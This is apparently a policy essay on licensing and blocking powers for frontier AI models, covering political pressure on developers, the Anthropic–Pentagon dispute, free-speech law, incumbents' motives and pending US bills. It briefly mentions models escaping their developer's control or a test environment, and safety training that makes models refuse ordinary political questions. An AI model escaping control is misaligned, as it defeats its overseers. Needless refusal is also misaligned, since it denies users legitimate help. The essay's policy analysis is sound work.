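Calder loses money every day it waits for approval, and the officials who can grant it may care about more than safety. A government that disliked Calder 4's answers about an election or a war could use the review to make Calder change them. Londoño thinks the risk of political retaliation is particularly high for AI because people use it to create expressive content.

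### How pressure can work without a refusal

Suppose the law requires the authority to license models that are "safe and trustworthy". An official mentions to Calder that the review is going well, but some colleagues find Calder 4 unfair to the president. Calder expects to earn $5 million a day from the model, so another 60 days of review would cost it $300 million. Retraining the model to be gentler about the president would cost $2 million. Calder could sue and might win, but the model would probably be obsolete before the case ended. Calder retrains the model and gets its license a week later.

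The government could not lawfully have ordered that change. It got the change anyway because the vague standard gave officials a plausible reason for delay, and because delay would have cost Calder far more than giving in. Calder will also need a license for its next model, probably from the same officials, which is another reason not to sue.

After a while, the official may not need to say anything. If Calder thinks there is more than a 1 in 150 chance that the model's political answers will cause a 60-day delay, it saves money on average by making the $2 million change before applying. The authority's records would then contain only approvals on technical grounds, so a researcher looking for political refusals would find none.

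This kind of pressure has limits. If Calder's customers noticed that the model flattered the president and took their business elsewhere, giving in could cost more than waiting. An employee might leak the conversation, or Calder might refuse on principle. Officials are most likely to get small changes that few users would notice, such as changing which facts the model mentions first.

Officials have less leverage if they can only block a release, because Calder may release the model on day 91 unless they find grounds to stop it. They could still hint that they might find such grounds.

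### China's filing rules

China openly requires generative AI services to meet political content rules before they can enter its market. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or that damages the country's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although the law calls this a filing, the regulator must accept it before the company can launch, so it works much like a license. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

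Under a 2024 technical standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. To pass, a model therefore has to discuss some political subjects acceptably instead of avoiding politics altogether.

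Mark and Scher cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example of real censorship. When users asked it to criticize the Communist Party or discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, it suggested talking about something else.

China has shown that a government can use approval to shape how a whole industry's models answer political questions. But Chinese law states the political standard openly, and developers have little hope of overturning it in court. An American license would probably have no political standard, so critics need other evidence that officials could bring politics into a technical review.

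### The override on emergency contraception

In 2011, the manufacturer of Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, asked the FDA to let it sell the drug without a prescription to people of all ages. At the time, girls under 17 needed a prescription. The FDA's reviewers supported the request, and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed that the drug was safe and effective for these girls to use without a prescription.

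On December 7, Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of health and human services, ordered Hamburg to refuse. She argued that the company had not studied the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of them only 11. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before. In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman called the decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". The FDA approved the drug for all ages that June, 18 months after the override.

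The case shows that expert reviewers don't keep politics out if a politician can overrule them. It also shows that a court can correct such a decision, though slowly. At one release every two and a half months, Calder would release seven versions in 18 months. But open overrides are rare. This was the FDA's first in more than 70 years of reviewing drugs before sale. The dispute was also about who could buy a pill, so it is only indirect evidence about control over speech.

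### Pressure on model values without a license

As a customer, the American government has also tried to influence models' values. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favor. Contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that violates them may have to pay for removing its model. The order also said the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

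A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what others may sell. But officials judge what counts as neutral, and a developer that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheapest to adjust it for everyone. Calder can still turn down a federal contract and keep its other customers, whereas if it were refused a license, it would lose all its American customers for that model.

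According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label from a law about sabotage by adversaries. He also warned that he might instead force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

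Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The dispute began over how the Pentagon could use Claude but grew to include the model's values. According to Lawfare, the government said it worried about hidden guardrails reflecting Anthropic's "private view of morality". Anthropic did not give in, and a judge suspended the measures within a month. A company in the same position would find it much harder to hold out if the government could also block the release of its next model.

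### Whether releasing a model is protected expression

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can demand of speakers, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not the weights, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person.

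Opponents of licensing mainly cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and challenged a rule that required an export license to publish it. A district court held that his program was speech. The appeals court did not extend protection to object code, the version that only a computer reads. Neither ruling binds other courts.

Mark and Scher think that a model has no speech rights of its own, but that its output is probably protected as its user's speech. Readers also have rights, such as the right to receive foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court has protected for Americans. If courts accept this reasoning, the authority could restrict protected speech by refusing Calder 4 a license because of its political answers, even though the weights are not speech.

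A license that people need before they can speak is a prior restraint, meaning the government restricts speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts allow such licenses only with safeguards. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The safeguards come largely from cases about licensing films and parades.

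The last safeguard conflicts with the usual AI license, which requires Calder to prove that its model is safe. If a court held that releasing a model is protected expression, Congress might have to turn the license into something closer to a power to block releases.

Mark and Scher write that a licensing rule would not need the procedural safeguards if a court found it content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what the model says. The Supreme Court has still required adequate standards to guide officials in such cases, so Congress could not simply tell the authority to license "trustworthy" models and leave the rest to its judgment.

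An AI test is easier to call content-neutral if it judges what a model does than if it judges what the model writes. Asking Calder 4 to break into a copy of a bank's computer system is a test of the first kind. If testers instead ask it how to make a pathogen more contagious, the government would probably have to defend the test under strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

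Mark and Scher think it could succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than the more abstract danger of losing control of AI.

Mark and Scher also raise an objection to their own argument. Safety training has side effects that researchers don't fully understand, and it can worsen a model's political biases. Suppose Calder trains its model to refuse questions about pathogens, and it also starts refusing to discuss how the government handled an epidemic. The license would then restrict political speech even though no official intended it. Mark and Scher hope that a better understanding of models will reduce such effects. Until then,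 the authority could test for unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

A law that openly favored one side's political views would almost certainly fail in court. An official who wanted models to favor those views would therefore have to ask for this informally. The leading case on informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, met with insurance executives and sent guidance letters urging companies to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she offered to go easy on one insurer's violations if it stopped insuring such groups.

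The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticize views and try to persuade people, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024)). Such pressure works, she explained, because a company in the middle usually cares less about the message than the speaker does, so it is less willing to anger its regulator (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*). Calder would often be in that position, since it has far more at stake in its license than in any one user's political question.

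Under *Vullo*, the official's hint to Calder was unlawful if it was a threat, but that would be hard to prove. *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true, and that the NRA still had to support them with evidence. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo, the official the NRA had sued, was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

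Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that it had. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no speech. The Pentagon had raised no concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the dispute became public, and in its memo justifying the designation, it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

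A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a similar designation under a different law. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed it, but found that the speech had not caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and acted against it only after it refused the contract term. The majority also held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge did not decide the speech question because she thought the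 statute did not authorize the designation.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing its speech. But it treats Trump's phrase "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as near admissions that the government was punishing Anthropic partly for its views.

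Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

If the authority delayed Calder's model for a stated safety reason, Calder would likewise have to prove that the real reason was political. Anthropic had angry public posts from the president and the defense secretary as evidence, and it still lost in one of two courts. An official who hinted only in private would leave much less evidence.

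### Which safeguards would help

Congress could limit the license to a short list of risks, such as the four in Amodei's June proposal. An official who disliked Calder 4's politics would then need a plausible complaint about hacking, weapons, loss of control or automated research to deny it a license. The list would have to stay technical, because adding "manipulation of public opinion" would require officials to judge political speech. The British AI Security Institute found that chatbots can sway people's political views, so the risk is real, but a license is an unusually dangerous way to deal with it.

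The law could also require written reasons. In the contraception case, Korman could compare Sebelius's explanation with the FDA's own findings. But officials can give written reasons that only restate the legal requirement. One of the laws used against Anthropic required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He stated this in his letter, but Lin found nothing in the record about which measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued. Some reasons involving biological weapons might have to stay secret, although a judge could review them privately.

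Requiring officials to explain why they refused a license doesn't help a developer that changes its model to avoid a refusal. A law could address this by requiring officials to record every change they request, name the risk listed in the law that justifies it, and publish the record after the licensing decision. This would discourage officials from hinting at changes they want, but it would not stop developers from guessing what those are.

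The authority could give every developer the same tests and deadlines and publish how long each review took, but it would still be hard to check whether it treated them equally. If it reviewed only six of Calder's models a year, and these took 75 days on average while other companies' took 60, the difference could be due to chance or to a technical cause, such as a new kind of safeguard. Publishing test scores would help more, because Calder could point to a rival that got a license with a worse score.

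An independent commission, with members from both parties serving fixed terms, would have no cabinet secretary above it to overrule its experts, but its independence would depend on whether the president could fire the commissioners. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Trade Commission while they challenged their dismissals, so legal limits on firing commissioners might not protect them. The head of an ordinary office has little protection, as the White House showed when it removed CAISI's director after four days.

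All of these safeguards depend on courts acting quickly. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. Judges might defer in the same way to an authority that cited national security. Congress could set a deadline for the court's decision and let Calder release the model if the government had not justified its refusal by then. Congress would have to accept some risk that a dangerous model reached the public because a judge was slow.

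### The levers that governments already hold

Supporters of licensing can reply that the government doesn't need a licensing system to pressure developers. It used contracts and a supply chain designation against Anthropic in February 2026, and export controls in June. Londoño argues that the White House needs only a legal tool it can use to retaliate against an AI company. A licensing system that lists the risks it covers, requires written reasons for decisions and allows fast appeals could give developers more protection than they have now.

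If Congress created a license and left the rest of the law alone, officials who failed to get what they wanted through the review could still threaten export controls or a designation. To prevent this, the statute would need to make the licensing process and its appeals the only way the government may restrict a model's sale over the risks the statute covers. The government could still choose its own suppliers, but it could not punish a supplier's other customers.

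Even then, a license would give officials a regular opportunity to make political requests of developers, which they lack today. The Pentagon had to confront Anthropic publicly and defend its actions in two courts. A licensing authority would have a reason to examine every new model from every developer, and a political request could pass as part of an ordinary review.

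## Why leading developers oppose a barrier that should protect them

The largest developers have a reason to want licensing if it would keep smaller rivals out, as Stigler's theory of regulation suggests. In that case, OpenAI and Microsoft seemed to argue against their own interests when they opposed government approval before the Senate in May 2025. But a company has good reason to oppose licensing if it expects officials to use a license against it.

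Two ideas that economists published in 1983 explain why people might expect incumbents to favor a license. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. The competitors charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its own prices. In their model, it gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Oliver Williamson had described an example in 1968, in which large, mechanized coal companies could benefit from high union wages across the industry because smaller mines needed more labor.

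Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes the politics of such measures. Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists had moral reasons, while the bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained customers when the legal stores closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. In 2023, a cynic could have cast the researchers who warned of catastrophe as the Baptists and OpenAI as the bootlegger.

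The comparison is imperfect because bootleggers ignored the liquor laws, whereas OpenAI would have to obey the licensing rules. The developers most like bootleggers would be those beyond the regulator's reach, such as foreign companies and people who share open-weight models.

### When a license pays for its holder

Calder profits from a license only if

G > C + D + rL,

where G is the extra profit it makes because rivals are shut out, C is its compliance cost, D is the profit it loses to delay, r is the chance of refusal and L is the loss if the authority refuses.

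G may be small because Calder's main rivals would also get licenses and could afford the process as easily as Calder. Marsh, the small company with $50 million in revenue, might not be able to afford it. But even if Marsh closed and all its customers moved to Calder, Calder's $10 billion in revenue would rise by only 0.5%.

A leading developer gains more from shutting out a small company if that company would have become a large one. OpenAI would have gained a great deal if a licensing requirement had kept Anthropic out of the market when it was a start-up about six years ago. But Calder would have to pay for its license now, without knowing which start-up would have become a threat.

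Delay hurts a leading developer because its model doesn't stay ahead for long. If Calder 4 would lead the market for 120 days before a rival overtook it, a 60-day review that delayed only Calder would take away half of that lead, but Calder would keep the full 120 days if the review delayed every competitor equally. Foreign and open-weight developers might not have to wait, and G could be negative if customers moved to them during the review.

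### What a 60-day delay could cost Anthropic

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would add 10%, or $18.5 million a day, a 60-day delay would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue, 55 times the $20 million compliance cost assumed earlier.

If Anthropic kept 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would lose about $440 million. Compliance would add $20 million, and a one-in-ten chance of losing a $1 billion model would add an expected $100 million. For Anthropic to break even on that model, the license would have to bring it about $560 million in extra profit. At the same margin, that would require $1.4 billion in extra sales, the combined revenue of 28 companies the size of Marsh.

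The loss would be smaller if rivals had to wait too. Some of the 10% gain would come from customers who switched from other developers, and Anthropic would lose fewer customers while those developers' new models were under review. If half of the gain came from switching and every developer waited equally long, the average loss of revenue would fall to about $550 million, which is still far more than the cost of compliance.

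### How well each explanation fits the record

The calculation shows that an incumbent can lose money from a license, but it doesn't show that money explains what the companies said. They may instead think licensing is a bad way to prevent a catastrophe. If so, they should support other measures against the same dangers, respond to new evidence and accept some disadvantages for their position. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It backed disclosure laws while it thought the risks were poorly understood, and asked for a blocking power after one of its own models had shown the danger. OpenAI's record fits less well, because Altman dropped his request for a license just as he came to think AGI was near. His argument about foreign competition would also have applied to his earlier proposal.

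A company that mainly fears delay will probably accept tests but resist any rule that makes it wait. OpenAI behaved this way until autumn 2026. The license it requested in 2023 would have applied only to future models, so the request placed no burden on it at the time. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI accepted mandatory tests but proposed letting a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

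The companies' conduct that November is harder to explain this way. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also pushed back its release schedule. If the training delay held up the finished model by the same six weeks, it would cost Anthropic about $780 million in revenue on the same assumptions. On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's intelligence relative to humans and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If a public authority judged that proof, the result would be close to the license OpenAI had rejected in June.

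But a company can end a voluntary delay when a rival pulls ahead, which it can't do while waiting for a license. The pause of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's November plan would also cost Anthropic less than a licensing delay of the same length, because the company could sell the new model during the pause.

A company that fears political leverage should want clear standards and access to courts, especially after a fight with the government. Anthropic had two fights with the government in 2026, with the Pentagon and over Fable 5, before Amodei asked in November for a process that would prevent arbitrary decisions. Yet in June he had asked for a new government power, only months after officials had used existing ones against his company. He may have expected a statute to restrain officials better than existing law did, or thought the danger justified the risk. There is less evidence that this fear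 influenced OpenAI and Microsoft, which gave competition and innovation as their reasons in 2025.

Companies might also ask only for what they think politicians will accept. OpenAI's reversal fits this explanation well. It asked for licensing in 2023, when senators were proposing it, and rejected the idea in 2025, when the committee's chairman called it heavy-handed. But Anthropic requested a blocking power in June 2026, the same month Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings had met "political intransigence in Washington". A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI's leaders as a growing political liability. They kept asking for regulation anyway, and in early December Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward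 without regulation".

They may have been looking ahead to January, when Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, who thought voters had shown in the midterms that they were "unhappy about AI". This could make the explanation fit, but it would also weaken it, because almost any position will match the views of either the current Congress or the next one.

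A company could also support regulation that suits it, such as rules requiring what it already does. Anthropic had a voluntary safety policy before it supported disclosure laws. It began working with embedded evaluators before Amodei proposed in November that Congress require them. It also waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve later ones. A law imposing these duties on everyone would create new costs for Anthropic's rivals but not for Anthropic, much as Salop and Scheffman described. Companies can also shape a law before they have to obey it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

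A sincere company would also adopt good practices first and then ask the law to require them of everyone. Amodei argues that a single company that didn't follow them would be enough to endanger the public. A company's motives are easier to judge when it asks the law to require more than it already does. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

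### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, not an approval regime, should discipline AI companies.

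Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies, but only on those the law covers. Amodei's plan is for frontier models, so a small custom model would fall outside it unless the law set a low threshold or counted the compute used to train the larger model it came from. Sacks had criticized the threshold in a bill drafted by Anthropic in October. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Congress could meet this objection by raising the threshold over time or basing it on a company's spending, but the law might then miss some dangerous small models.

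Parts of the November plan would burden Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. The waiting period would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a start-up still catching up might not have to wait. An industry-wide slowdown could suit Anthropic better, because it might keep the leading company in front. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slower pace.

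### The leaked draft bill

The bill that Sacks criticized in October became public because Politico obtained a confidential copy that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that it put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive.

The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have had to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model. The draft would also have preempted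 state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting.

Those laws included SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act treated these laws in much the same way, but that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

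Hashim thinks the draft reflects both business interests and a fear of the executive branch, and its contents are consistent with both motives. Under such a law, Commerce probably couldn't have shut down Fable 5 within hours, because a judge would first have had to find an imminent risk of disaster.

The draft fits Sacks's charge less well because it would have protected every developer from a sudden shutdown, not only Anthropic. It also let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he was right, even a start-up above the threshold could have afforded one, which would weaken Sacks's fear that the rules would be too expensive for small companies. The safety advocates worried instead that the rules would be too easy on large companies.

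Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill translated the company's published framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft omitted some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new. He also called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

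In early December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the preemption language was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he also said Anthropic's position had not changed. But the blocking power he proposed in November, which covered training and internal deployment, was much broader than the one in the draft. Either the draft misrepresented what Anthropic wanted or the criticism changed the company's mind, and its public statements don't show which.

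### Conduct that fits several explanations

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each explanation would have led an observer to expect what the companies did.

| Conduct | Sincere doubts about licensing | Cost of delay | Fear of political leverage | Political climate | Rules that suit the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI requests a license for future models, 2023 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
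| OpenAI and Microsoft reject approval, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI accepts tests but not a veto, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic requests a blocking power, June 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Anthropic's draft requires a court order, October 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its own training, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |

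Altman's answer to Cruz in May 2025 is the weakest evidence about motives, because all five explanations predict it. Anthropic's delay in training is stronger evidence, since a company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to choose it. But the company may still gain from looking responsible. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly.

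A company can also have several motives at once. Amodei could believe that a blocking power would prevent a catastrophe, want a court to restrain the officials who held it, and know that his company could afford to comply.

### Why a motive does not refute an objection

Even if Calder opposes licensing only to avoid losing $1 billion in sales, it might still be right that a clean test can't prove a model safe. Anyone can check that argument without knowing who made it or why. Likewise, the bootleggers' profits didn't show whether closing liquor stores on Sundays was good for the public.

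A company's self-interest is not enough to refute its position on licensing. If it were, legislators would have to dismiss both OpenAI's request for licensing in 2023 and its rejection of licensing in 2025, leaving them with no more reason to reject licensing than to adopt it. They would also have to dismiss objections from start-ups that couldn't afford licensing, even though legislators need to know about those costs.

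Motives matter more when a company asks people to take its word for something. If Calder says a review would cost $1 billion, legislators should ask to see its accounts, and if it says its safeguards stop 99% of attacks, legislators should have someone else test them. A company with a stake in the outcome may also say only true things but leave out facts that hurt its case. Altman, for example, warned senators about the American lead over China without saying how long that lead was.

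## What the licensing and blocking proposals would require

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed licensing frontier models, blocking them in emergencies, and testing them without any power to license or block them. None of these proposals had become law. They differ most in what a developer may do if the government hasn't decided. A developer that needs a license must wait for approval, while one subject only to a blocking power may release its model unless the government stops it.

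### From a licensing framework to a testing bill

The one-page framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 called for licensing developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a license, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. People harmed by a model could sue. The framework left most details open and set no compute threshold, deadline or appeals process.

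The senators' next proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is harder to classify. It would create a Department of Energy program to test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would look for dangers such as loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries", according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Developers would have to give the program information and could not deploy a model until they had met the program's requirements.

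Whether the bill requires a license depends on what "complied" means. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on selling a model until it meets the bill's safety criteria, which would be a licensing requirement. ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes a duty to comply with the program's obligations, which a developer could meet by handing over its model and data, regardless of the test results.

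The bill's text fits the second reading better. The stated purpose of the program in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress the evidence it needs to oversee AI. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill also requires a plan for permanent oversight that recommends "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and other rules. Congress would hardly need that advice if the bill already created a license. The plan would be due within 360 days and could address nationalization, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

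The bill would therefore create neither a license nor a blocking power, though it could work like a license if developers had to wait months for the department to finish its tests. The penalty for releasing a model without complying would be at least $1 million a day. If Calder 4 earned $5 million a day, Calder could pay the minimum fine and still profit, so the penalty would deter it only if a court set the fine much higher.

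In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on the bill, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill has not become law.

### The FRONTIER Act in July and December

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered the workforce, AI literacy and international standards. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors.

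The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year |
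| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

None of these duties requires the government to approve a model. A large developer needs a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but to register it only has to file a statement and pay a fee.

The bill covers any single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Information that people can already find elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is also an AI model. Calder therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model would give the same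 one, though it could under the test of added risk that Anderljung and colleagues proposed.

The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would write into law the comparison that gave a break-even chance of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example. Developers would still hire the verifiers, but a new under secretary of commerce would license them and set rules on their independence. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

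Continuous assessment might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. After the first suitable verifier got its license, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one.

Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it caused no harm, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". It's unclear whether a model that briefly got out of a test environment would count. Khan, criticizing a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, noted that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

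The July bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of catastrophic risk.

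A developer that kept a model running after an emergency order suspended it would owe up to $10 million a day, twice what Calder 4 earns. The fine for failing to publish a report would be up to $1 million a day. Deliberately violating an emergency order would also be a crime.

By early December, Trahan had produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models.

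The clearest change concerns state law. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The July bill narrowed the ban to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, praised it for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The December version would leave stronger state laws in force. It also lost its Republican lead sponsor, though Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte.

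### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. It is the only one of the three main bills that would require a license. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, although the White House insists that developers need no permission.

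The comparison gives no compute threshold, deadline or route of appeal for MONITOR, and the burden of the license would depend on those details. A statute that required a decision within 30 days and allowed a quick appeal to a judge would delay Calder 4 for a third as long as the 90-day review assumed earlier. Without a deadline, the delay could be indefinite.

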